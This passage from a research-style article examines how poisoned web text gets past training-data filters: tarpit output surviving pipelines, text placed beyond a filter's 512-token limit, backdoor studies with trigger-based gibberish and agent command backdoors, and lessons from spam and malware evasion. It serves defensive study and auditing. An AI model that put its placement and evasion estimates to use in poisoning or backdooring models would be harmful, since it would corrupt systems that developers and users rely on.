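| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

The text in every row is nonsense. A filter based on meaning would reject all six versions, so the large differences within a column measure how the pipeline responds to form. Auditors can use the same design on their own pipelines by running harmless test pages through them and recording which stage removes each page.

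Most of the differences follow from published rules, including C4's line rule, which had a large effect on the pages without end punctuation. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the dataset, C4 keeps only lines that end in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, and then drops any page with fewer than five sentences. Penedo and colleagues tried the line rule for FineWeb and found that it improved one benchmark more than any other C4 rule did, but discarded about 30 percent of the tokens. They replaced it with a rule that drops a page if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removed only about 10 percent of the tokens.

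Shorter paragraphs violated FineWeb's rule against pages made up mostly of very short lines. C4 lacks that rule, but its minimums for words per line and sentences per page probably explain its smaller drop. The extra symbols violated a Gopher rule that limits certain symbols, and the missing common words violated another that requires at least two words from a short list that includes "the" and "of". C4's pipeline applies neither Gopher rule, so its results did not change.

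Trafilatura discarded the list of links as navigation, so FineWeb's filters read the same text whether a page had 5 links or 60. C4's full-page rendering kept the links. They hurt a page's chances of passing C4's filters, possibly because the language test runs before the line rules and therefore reads the link text.

C4's 49.2 percent for the original layout is a result of its list of blocked words. The researchers had based their Markov text on a 19th-century scientific book that discusses sexual selection, and C4 rejected about half of the pages for that reason, not because it recognized them as nonsense. The choice of book made less difference to FineWeb, which kept 96.7 percent of the pages when the researchers used modern web text instead. The DataComp-LM classifier rejected every page in the original layout, but its scores for other documents suggest that this was not a success for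 learned classifiers.

### Reading the words is not checking them

When Zhang and colleagues ran that classifier without the rules that normally come first, it rated 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also approved 89.7 percent of Iocaine's output, which contains no articles. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain an average score of 1.21 and FineWeb 1.14. Both are far below FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3, so these averages do not show that most of the poison would get in, only that the score does not help detect the errors.

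These results combine two problems that need different remedies. A rule that counts line endings gives the same result whatever else the lines contain. A filter that reads the words could do better, as the perplexity filter did with Nepenthes once the tags were removed. But Poison Fountain's errors are often hard to detect even for a filter that reads every word. A sentence that names a nonexistent version of the Python programming language is as fluent as one that names a real version, so catching the error requires some knowledge of Python.

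Language models have some of that knowledge, but the six that the researchers tested were poor judges. Given the same instructions as the human reviewers, the models had agreement scores with them of 0.16 to 0.57 on the chance-corrected scale. Three models found nearly the right overall defect rate but flagged the wrong documents. Most of the missed defects were broken logic and misused functions, which a reader can recognize only by following the whole document. Stronger models might do better, and for code a developer can also run the program and test its behavior. Zhang and colleagues recommend such checks and also recommend tracking where data comes from, for example by watching for the addresses of poisoning services that the services' users disclose online.

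The filters also largely failed to distinguish clean text from poison that other researchers had already shown to work. Zhang and colleagues tested three published sets of poisoned examples, each paired with clean originals: 445 movie reviews, 180 programs and 2,000 answers from data used to train chatbots. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. For the reviews, the three web pipelines did not distinguish between the two versions. A perplexity filter removed slightly more of the poisoned reviews, which contained a rare word as a trigger.

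The poisoned examples did better than the clean ones under some of the filters. Many of the clean chatbot answers were brief refusals, and the poisoned versions replaced them with longer, fluent answers that scored better on rules about length. The test is a little artificial, since movie reviews and chatbot answers of this kind would not normally pass through a web pipeline. But comparing each poisoned example with its clean version makes it a fair test of whether the filters react to the poison itself, and they mostly did not.

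### From a tarpit into a released dataset

Documents that survive a reproduced pipeline matter only if crawlers collect them. Zhang and colleagues found eight public addresses that members of online communities had named as sources of generated text, and searched for them in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026. The archives held 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses, including 495 from the Nepenthes maze and 14 from Poison Fountain. One of the other five addresses used a script to display its text in the browser, and Common Crawl had saved the page without the text.

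Removing duplicates would do little against Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, the two better-known tools, because they had only 16 repeats among 525 archived copies. It would remove more from the blogger's tarpit, which reused a small stock of pages, so its 179 copies came down to 55 documents. Developers also cannot search for known errors, because every defect the reviewers confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in the 2,000 responses.

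The results for the archived documents were similar to those for the documents the team had collected or generated itself. All ten archived code files from Poison Fountain passed StarCoder2's pipeline, and 3.0 percent of the archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's.

The researchers tested that last figure, a survival rate of 3.0 percent, against the real FineWeb, which includes crawls up to June 2025. They searched two crawls from that year, in which Common Crawl had saved 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze. At that rate, about one of these pages should have reached the dataset. They found exactly one among more than 443 million documents, and its time stamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. One sentence on the page mentions the Red Sox and the Dutch and ends "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with a confidence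 of 0.985.

A single page can't confirm the predicted rate with any precision, but it proves that tarpit output can pass through every stage of a real pipeline. Poison Fountain is too recent to have been in that version of FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the output they collected, so their experiments don't show whether it would change a model's behavior.

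## Does a gap in the filter's reading amount to a working attack?

Unread text makes a working attack only if all of the following are true:

1. The filter leaves part of the document unread.
2. The attacker knows, or can guess, which part.
3. The model trains on that part.
4. Poison in that part changes how the model behaves.
5. No other stage removes the poison.

Developers' published length limits already establish the first point for many filters. Researchers have tested the other points separately, but apparently not all together, and mostly with poison that a filter could have read. Their results suggest that a gap matters most for crude poison, because fluent poison often passes filters that read all of it.

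### What an attacker can know

Graf and colleagues point out that the developers of open datasets name their sources and release their filtering tools, so an attacker can test a text on those tools before publishing it. But commercial developers may crawl different pages at different intervals and apply filters that nobody outside has seen. An attacker who targets them gets no feedback until a new model comes out, and even then can't tell which stage removed the poison.

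Keeping the filter's details secret is weak protection, however, because an attacker may need only a rough guess. Filters with a length limit usually start at the top of the document, and many stop at 512 tokens. The guess fails if the developer uses a much longer limit or sliding windows, which cover the whole document. A developer whose filter covers the whole document loses little by disclosing that.

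How much of the document the attacker controls probably matters more. Someone who submits a whole file decides how it opens, how long it is and where each passage goes, while someone who comments on a news article controls only the comment. How far down the comment appears depends on the article, and so, largely, does whether the page passes. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, with feedback from public filters after each round, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

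### What reaches the model

In pretraining, the text beyond a filter's limit normally reaches the model. The simplest kind of packing joins documents end to end, so one that runs past the end of a sequence continues in the next. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) describes a method that splits only documents too long for a single sequence, and it also keeps the ends of those documents. On a web corpus, it needed only 0.0024 percent more sequences than simple joining.

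A cut between sequences could separate a trigger from the behavior that should follow it, but this is rare. If documents are simply joined and cut into 8,192-token sequences, the length Olmo 3 uses, the chance that a cut falls inside a given 100-token passage is 99 ÷ 8,192, or about 1.2 percent.

A passage's position may also affect how well the model learns it. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that models recite memorized text much less readily when it sits deeper in the context window, but a model can pick up a preference without memorizing any sentence. The relevant position is the one in the training sequence, and simple joining can put the last paragraph of the 3,000-token bicycle guide anywhere in a sequence, including at the start. If the packing method keeps the guide whole, at least 2,900 tokens come before the last 100, which might give some protection.

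Fine-tuning tools, by contrast, often discard text. Hugging Face's fine-tuning library TRL cuts each example at 1,024 tokens by default, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify. A training tool from the chipmaker Cerebras likewise removes the end of an overlong answer by default. If a filter reads the first 512 tokens of a 3,000-token example, it leaves 2,488 unread. With TRL's default, the last 1,976 are discarded, so the model trains on only 512 of the unread tokens. A filter that read the first 1,024 tokens would leave no gap here, if it counted tokens the same way as TRL.

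Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also describes packing modes that split long examples and keep every token. An engineer who switches from the defaults to one of these modes to avoid wasting data could open a gap without changing the filter, so it is worth checking the two limits together whenever either changes.

### How much poison it takes

A widely cited estimate of how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which all came from the two smallest sizes,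 trained on half or twice as many.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The same was true when the team poisoned fine-tuning data and increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

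Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, however. Souly and colleagues also put the poison straight into the training data, where no filter could remove it, and did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is still unclear whether the finding holds for larger models or more harmful behavior.

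More harmful backdoors seem to need more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents that operate a computer's command line issue an attacker's command. When they poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived all the later training on clean data and was stronger in larger models. The model with four billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for the model with 600 million. But in a single training run with a less effective trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the larger model's rate was 1.4 percent. The gibberish attack had a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents.

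By contrast, the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more during fine-tuning in larger models. Their poisoned texts had labels marking who was speaking. Texts without the labels look more like ordinary comments, but no shift from them remained in the largest model after fine-tuning.

The results may differ because clean fine-tuning data affect how a model answers ordinary questions but do little to correct a backdoor, since they never contain its trigger. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is right.

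### The missing experiment

All these teams added the poison directly to the training data. Hu and colleagues, for example, mixed theirs into FineWeb after its filters had run. Searches of the preprint server arXiv for work since 2025 found no study that placed poison beyond a filter's length limit and then trained a model on the documents that passed the filter. There may be such a study that is older or not on arXiv.

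Souly and colleagues' 250-document result does not show that poison placed beyond the text a filter reads would work. Their documents had at most 1,000 characters of ordinary text, or roughly 250 tokens, before the trigger, so a filter that read the first 512 tokens would have reached the gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough if thousands of harmless tokens came first. The model learns from later tokens too, so there is no obvious reason for the effect to disappear, but it could be weaker.

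A developer could test this by placing a harmless invented fact, such as the name of a nonexistent bicycle company, at several depths in test documents. The developer would then run the documents through the real filter, train a small model on those that passed, and check from which depths the model had learned the fact.

### From a comment to the training set

The best estimate of how often planted text reaches a training set comes from Graf and colleagues, who call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

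P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Whether a gap in the filter's reading amounts to a working attack depends on the chances that an outsider can place text on a page from the crawl, that the text is still there after crawling and extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

For public comments, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. Extraction kept 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments, which they had placed in saved copies of pages to avoid posting on real websites. Of the pages that still contained them, 28.8 percent passed the general rules, 40.4 percent of those passed the English filters, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which makes 5.5 percent overall. The result is

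0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

Graf and colleagues note that this is about twice the 0.067 percent of documents in the Olmo 3 data that come from Wikipedia. But to poison that many pages, an attacker would have to post a comment on every page in the crawl that has comments.

The 3.4 percent is also probably too high, because it includes pages that display comments but don't let strangers post. In a separate count, at most 23 percent of pages with comments accepted posts without an account. If we count only those pages and assume they pass the later stages equally often, the estimate falls to about 0.03 percent. Spam protection and moderators would lower it further. The filtering figure comes from one public pipeline, and others may be stricter or more lenient.

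The figures also suggest that hiding a comment from the filters would gain an attacker very little, since most of the pages fail because of their other text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time. If the filters skipped comments, poisoned pages would presumably pass at about that rate, which would raise the overall estimate only from 0.13 to 0.18 percent.

Advertisements are a much worse route. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on archived pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, about three quarters of the slots held separate frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. The few slots with readable text contained only automatic link suggestions and stray code, so running scripts would not have put advertisers' text into the training data either.

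### What 0.13 percent means for 250 documents

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set at this rate, an attacker would have to try about

250 ÷ 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages

chosen at random from the crawl. Only about 6,300 of them would have comments, and the attacker could skip the others. Graf and colleagues put the requirement at 100,000 to one million pages and consider that feasible with automated commenting.

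This calculation combines two experiments that used very different poison. The documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, an attacker would need 8,400 surviving comments to match the study's 420,000 tokens, and so about 212,000 pages with comments. Long stretches of gibberish would probably also fail the filters more often than short, fluent comments do.

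Planted preferences might need far more text. The lowest dose Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001 percent of the training tokens. In a training set of one trillion tokens, that is 10 million tokens, or 200,000 surviving comments from about five million pages. The number would be lower if, as with the gibberish backdoor, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but nobody has tested this for preferences.

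Anthropic believes attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get text they control into a training set, rather than by the exact number of examples. The HalfLife figures support this for comments.

### Where poison gets lost

Real propaganda campaigns have had very uneven success in reaching models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research lab at the Atlantic Council, tested whether a large Llama model could continue propaganda articles from their opening sentences. The model could not reproduce articles from one Russian site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. It recited another Russian article, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times, almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored many pages from a Chinese network without their text because scripts loaded the text separately. The audit tested only one model,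 an older one, and a model may learn from an article it can't recite, so the failures do not prove that filters removed anything.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step on poisoned pages that had passed the filters, using a model that rephrased one paragraph at a time.

| Poison | What they checked for | Survival rate |
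|---|---|---|
| False preference for a company | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the instructions | The repeated text | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore destroys most backdoors of these kinds but preserves most false claims. It also has to process the whole page, so a developer who rewrites every document this way has some protection even against text beyond the filter's limit.

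Ordinary quality filters can catch crude poison too. In *Winter Soldier*, a classifier rated all of the undisguised poison examples as low quality, and the paper concludes that a perplexity filter would also work. Each example was a separate jumble of unrelated words, no more than 512 tokens long, so the classifier probably read it in full. The same jumble at the end of a long, well-written document might not have affected the rating at all.

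Fluent poison, by contrast, passed the filters about as often as clean text in the paired tests by Zhang and colleagues. It therefore doesn't depend on a gap in the filter's reading, and closing the gap would not stop it.

Attempts to evade a filter can also weaken the poison. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a filter for image-text pairs. The filter compares each example with the rest of the dataset and looks for signs of a coordinated attack, such as a phrase that recurs with unrelated images. Across 19 attack setups, it removed 98.4 percent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 percent of the clean ones.

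The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. In one attack, changing both the images and the wording reduced the share of poison that the filter caught to 1 percent. But even with no filter, the altered attack succeeded only 8.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for the original. A second attack remained more effective after it was altered. Varying its wording reduced the share caught to 12.7 percent and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. Without a filter, the original version had succeeded about 31 percent of the time.

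These results come from image data and may not carry over to text. In one series of tests, the filter also missed the poison at all four rates below 5 percent, while the pretraining attacks above used 0.1 percent or less. Still, an attacker who put poison in text the filter does not read could avoid a drawback of the first attack, because they would not have to reword the poison to get it past the filter. However, the poison's position in the document might make it less effective.

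## What spam filters learned

Spammers adapt their messages to filters, so email has a long record of the gaps attackers found and the fixes developers tried. The parallel with training data is imperfect because a spam message has to be legible to a person and make its offer before they lose interest, while poisoned data only has to affect a model.

### Disguised words, hidden text and images

Early spam filters used hand-written rules that looked for words such as "free". *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) describes how spammers responded by misspelling these words or breaking them up with punctuation. Recipients could still read the words, but the filters no longer recognized them. There were too many variants to list. *Fighting spam with data compression models* (Bratko, 2006) cites a count of 1.3 sextillion legible ways to write the name of one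 drug.

Some spammers added text that the filter read and the recipient never saw. An HTML email can contain comments, which mail programs do not display. When a spammer put a comment in the middle of a word, a filter that read the HTML processed the word as two pieces, but the recipient saw it whole. This is an insertion in Ptacek and Newsham's sense, because the filter accepts text that the receiving program discards. A filter can prevent this by removing the markup before it analyzes the text.

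Spammers also moved their text into images, which left text filters with almost nothing to read. Developers added optical character recognition, which converts pictures of text into text, and spammers distorted the letters to defeat it. Bhowmick and Hazarika considered character recognition only partly effective. Developers then collected fingerprints of known spam images, and one company's database held more than 40 million spam fingerprints by mid-2012. Spammers responded by changing each image slightly so that it no longer matched.

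Filters that read characters instead of words handled disguised spellings better. Bratko's filter builds one compression model from spam and another from legitimate mail. Each model compresses text by predicting the next character, so it works best on messages that resemble the text it was built from. The filter assigns each message to the class whose model compresses it more. A misspelled word still shares some character sequences with the original, so nobody has to list the variants.

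Independent tests supported the idea. In 2005, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations, tested 53 spam filters from 17 organizations on 318,482 messages. Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, singled out the compression filters for strong performance.

### Innocent words that outweigh the rest

Many spam filters of that period used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It adds up the evidence as

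log-odds of spam = ln(P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)).

Words more common in spam raise the sum, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks any message with a sum above zero. A message contains three words that are each 20 times as common in spam, and its other words are neutral. Its sum is 3 × ln 20 ≈ 8.99, which means odds of 8,000 to 1 that it is spam.

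The spammer now mounts a good-word attack by adding thirteen words that are twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each contributes ln ½ ≈ −0.69, for a total of −9.01. The sum falls to −0.02 and the filter delivers the message, although it has read all three suspicious words and weighted them correctly. Neutral words would not have worked because they add nothing to the sum, though they would dilute the average in a classifier such as fastText.

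In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter chooses its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both blocked 10 percent of legitimate messages, a high rate that the researchers attributed partly to mislabeled mail.

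The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, using the most effective word list in each case.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No benefit | No benefit |
| Common English words | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| After 3,000 to 4,300 test messages to the filter | 59 | 20 |
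| After 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to a spam message made it look slightly more like spam to the filter, because spammers were already using such words. An attacker with no access to the filter could find fairly effective words by comparing public collections of spam and ordinary English. An attacker who could send test messages through the filter needed far fewer added words to get spam past it, especially against the maximum entropy filter.

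That filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes on normal mail, but it was easier to defeat because it gave some words very large weights. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail could cancel 63 percent of the excess score of a typical blocked message, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek restricted the weights more tightly, attackers who could test messages against the filter needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but it was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on ordinary documents is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an adversary.

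Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed filter that would treat common words as neutral and trust only words from the recipient's vocabulary that an outsider could not easily guess. This approach suits a personal filter better than one shared by millions of people, which has no private vocabulary to draw on.

Lowd and Meek doubted that developers could detect the added words by looking for suspicious lists, since a spammer could work the words into normal prose. Making the filter's answers partly random would not help much, because an attacker could send more test messages and average the results. They concluded, "The only remedy we know of is frequent retraining."

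The researchers ran a preliminary test of that remedy. Before retraining, attacks based on test messages cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63 to 87 percent and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99 percent. The researchers then added altered spam to the training data and gave it extra weight, after which both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the training and test messages drew on the same lists of added words, so the experiment shows that the filters can recover from a known attack, not how they would handle a new one.

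### Judging a message by its worst part

A filter that separates the innocent words from the suspicious ones might not need to have seen the attack before. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each message into parts and treated it as spam if at least one part looked like spam. Their filter used multiple-instance learning, which needs a label only for the whole message and works out during training which parts are responsible. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that part *i* is spam, then

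P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If one part of a message has a spam probability of 0.95 and another has 0.02, the combined probability is 1 − 0.05 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95, so the harmless-looking part doesn't lower the message's score.

The researchers compared several ways of splitting messages, using 36,674 emails in order of arrival. They trained each filter on one batch without added words, then tested it on the next batch after adding innocent words to half of its spam. The table shows the share of all spam that the filters caught when 90 percent of the messages they flagged were spam. Logistic regression and the support vector machine both classify messages by adding up weighted features.

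| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine, whole message | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression, two halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression, words grouped by type | 96.3% | 92.7% |

These figures understate the attack's effect because half of the spam was unaltered. A filter that missed every altered message could still catch about 49 percent of the total. Naive Bayes therefore missed nearly all of the altered spam.

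The most successful method sorted the words of each message into three groups, according to whether they had been typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral in the training data. Added innocent words went into the legitimate group and left the score of the spam group almost unchanged. In an extreme test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the training data and the words the filter had chosen, so they added every useful innocent word to all the spam. The grouped filter still caught 74.3 percent, compared with less than 6 percent for the three whole-message filters, but it also raised many more false alarms. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

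Splitting a message into halves is closer to the windows that dataset filters use, but it failed because the halves grow with the message. Suppose a spammer adds 500 innocent words to the end of a 200-word message. Each half then has 350 words, and the first contains all 200 original words plus 150 innocent ones. With fixed windows of 100 words, the first two would contain only spam, because the extra text creates more windows instead of diluting the existing ones.

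But when the researchers spread the added words throughout the message, the share of spam caught by the two-halves filter fell to 50.6 percent. Windows of 100 words would also have mixed the added words with the original ones. Grouping words by type was unaffected because it ignores their position, but it works only if individual words give the spam away.

The formula also differs from a rule that takes the maximum score, because many low scores can combine into a high one. The bicycle guide, with ten windows at 0.02 and one at 0.95, gets 0.96, almost the same as its maximum. But an innocent document with 40 windows at 0.02 would get 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55, even though its maximum is 0.02, and an exclusion filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. This is rarely a problem in a message with two or three parts, but it makes the formula unsuitable for long documents without some correction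 for length.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and innocent groups, so that only suspicious words counted. Adding innocent words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7 percent of spam, because innocent words also help to distinguish ordinary messages. Malware researchers later developed the principle of counting only suspicious evidence in networks with non-negative weights.

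The case for scoring by parts is strong in principle, but this evidence comes from simulated attacks rather than years of use against real spammers.

### Reading only the start of a message

At TREC 2007, some very accurate filters ignored most of any long message. Sculley and Wachman's filters, described in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, used only the first 3,000 characters. They list this limit among the measures that made the software fast enough for the evaluation. The filters split those characters into overlapping sequences of four, which made them less sensitive to disguised spellings.

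The main public test set contained 50,199 spam messages and 25,220 legitimate ones. Three versions of the filter had ranking errors of about 0.01 percent, meaning that each would rate a random legitimate message as more suspicious than a random spam message about once in 10,000 times. Reading further into each message could hardly have improved that result.

This success is probably due largely to spam being written for people to read. Few people would read as far as an offer on the third page, so the opening usually contains the evidence that a message is spam. Raw email also begins with headers that record the sender and the message's route, and a filter that reads from the top may learn from those too. Finally, the test spam was sent before these filters existed, so nobody had written it to exploit a 3,000-character limit.

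A short reading limit can even protect a filter from the good-word attack. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a compression filter that read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message by default. They put the innocent words at the end of each message, where the filter often did not reach them. With 500 words added, the filter caught 70.2 percent of spam at a limit of 5,000 bytes and 62.7 percent at 10,000 bytes, because the higher limit let it read more of the text meant to mislead it.

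The advantage depends on the spammer putting the innocent words last. If they came first, the short limit would make the filter worse. So the TREC results do not show that reading only the start remained safe once spammers could adapt to it, and Sculley and Wachman did not report a comparison with whole messages. The argument about human readers also does not apply to training data, because a language model learns from the whole document.

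### Gmail's encoder and newer classifiers

Disguised spellings were still a problem in the 2020s, so Google built RETVec, the character-based encoder in Gmail's spam filter. An encoder turns text into numbers for a classifier. TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system* quotes Google describing RETVec as resistant to typing errors, inserted or deleted characters and look-alike letters. It works in more than 100 languages without the text being cleaned first.

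Google (2023) reported that replacing the previous encoder raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent, reduced false positives by 19.4 percent and cut the classifier's use of Google's specialized processors by 83 percent. If these figures are right, the new encoder improved filtering with less computation, which is unusual. But Google was evaluating its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because Gmail's data is private.

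A detection rate can rise by 38 percent of its original value only if it starts below about 72.5 percent, but providers advertise much higher rates. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) repeats the statement that Gmail blocks 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. A rate that high can't rise by 38 percent, so the 38 percent improvement may concern one classifier, or messages that earlier defenses had not already stopped.

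RETVec addresses only one of the gaps described above. An encoder that recognizes a disguised word restores the evidence against the message, but innocent words can still outweigh that evidence in the classifier.

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) found that spam filters built on the language models GPT-2 and BERT were still susceptible to added words. However, the filters read at most 32 tokens of each message, so words added after that point could have no effect, and both models are several years old. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a large current model would handle the full text.

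### Retraining and checks on the sender

Sculley and Wachman's experiments provide better evidence for continual retraining than Lowd and Meek's small test, because they followed long streams of real mail. In the standard task, the filter received the correct label after every message. In another, it received labels for only the first 10,000 messages and classified the rest without them. Ranking error roughly doubled on the public test set, from about 0.010 to 0.022 percent. On a private collection of about 162,000 messages, it rose to between 4 and 14 times its former level but stayed below 0.07 percent. Sculley and Wachman concluded that spam changes measurably over time, whether or not spammers are reacting to a particular filter.

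Filters also need feedback on mail to the users they protect. When the filters received labels only for messages to some of the users, their ranking error was at most 0.02 percent for those users and nearly 2 percent for everyone else. With 1,000 labels for messages the filter was unsure about, the best version had an error of 0.014 percent, compared with about 3 percent when the 1,000 messages were chosen at random. Labeling uncertain messages uses reviewers' time efficiently, but reviewers would not be asked about a spam message that the filter confidently rated as innocent.

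Retraining also has drawbacks. If spam contains many innocent words, the filter may learn to treat those words as signs of spam and start blocking legitimate mail. This happened in an experiment described in Virus Bulletin. Users also make mistakes when they report messages, and spammers write part of the data the filter learns from. Jorgensen and colleagues add that retraining on altered spam helps only while new messages contain the same added words. Even so, retraining has the strongest measured support of the defenses considered here, provided that users keep reporting messages.

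Checks on the sender do not depend on a message's wording. Authentication lets a receiving server verify that a message came from the domain it names, for example by checking a cryptographic signature. Reputation is the record of what that domain or server has sent before. Reputation depends on authentication, since a good record is of little use if anyone can forge the name attached to it. Authentication alone does not show that a sender is trustworthy, because a spammer can authenticate a newly bought domain.

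A message's content is sometimes not enough to identify it as unwanted. When spammers forge someone's address as the sender, other servers may send that person delivery-failure notices. Bhowmick and Hazarika describe a test of six open-source filters on 49,086 messages. The filters caught 98 percent of spam overall but misclassified nearly all of these notices, which made up about 1 percent of the spam. An unwanted notice can have the same text as a genuine one; the difference is whether the recipient sent the original message. Authentication addresses the forgery that leads to the unwanted notices.

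Spammers can get around reputation checks by sending mail from hijacked computers, at least until the owners' reputations suffer. The experiments in this section mainly tested what filters could learn from messages, so they do not measure how much sender checks contribute. The argument for these checks is good, but there is less evidence here for their effect than for the effect of retraining.

Researchers have also applied email filters to web pages. For a 2007 competition, Cormack's *Content-based Web Spam Detection* combined ten classifiers, each built with one of two email filters. These classified whole websites using text from the home page, the site's name and the names of sites it linked to or that linked to it. Some of this evidence came from outside the page, much as a mail server's record comes from outside the message, so an author can't change all of it by rewriting the text.

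## What malware scanners learned

Malware scanners, which check files for harmful programs, resemble dataset filters more closely than spam filters do in one respect. A computer runs code at the end of a file as readily as code at the start, so an attacker loses little by putting harmful code where the scanner doesn't check.

### Files too large to scan

Scanners limit how much they read because reading takes time and memory, and an enormous file could halt the scanner. ClamAV, a free scanner, skips any file larger than 100 MB by default, according to its *clamd.conf* manual page. It also stops after 400 MB of data from a single input. The second limit matters mostly for archives such as ZIP files, because ClamAV unpacks them and counts both the archive and its contents toward the total.

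An older version of the documentation, in Open Build Service's *clamav document maxsize.patch*, gives limits of 25 MB and 100 MB, so the developers have since raised both fourfold. According to that version, when a file exceeded a limit, the program stopped scanning and marked the file "OK", the same mark it gave to files it had read in full and found clean. Administrators can turn on an alert for files that exceed the limits, but it is still off by default. The alert does not mean that a file is infected, so administrators who turn it on also need a procedure for files of unknown status.

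Other vendors made similar choices. Oracle's *Maximum file size to scan* describes a storage product that does not scan files over 1 GB but lets users open them by default. Oracle reasons that files this large are usually databases and seldom programs. That is sensible for ordinary files, but an attacker can enlarge a file with padding, which is filler that doesn't change what the file does. In early 2023 the criminals behind the Emotet malware padded their documents and programs to more than 500 MB, according to Trend Micro's *Emotet returns, now adopts binary padding for evasion*. The padding entry under *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, lists several other groups that have used padding.

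Simple padding is easy to remove. In *Size Matters for Many Security Controls*, the security consultant Xavier Mertens describes deleting most of the filler from a padded file and then analyzing the rest as usual. This worked because the filler was a long run of zeros. A scanner that removed such filler before measuring a file's size would skip fewer files, but a file padded with varied filler would still exceed the size limit.

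### Files that scanners and computers read differently

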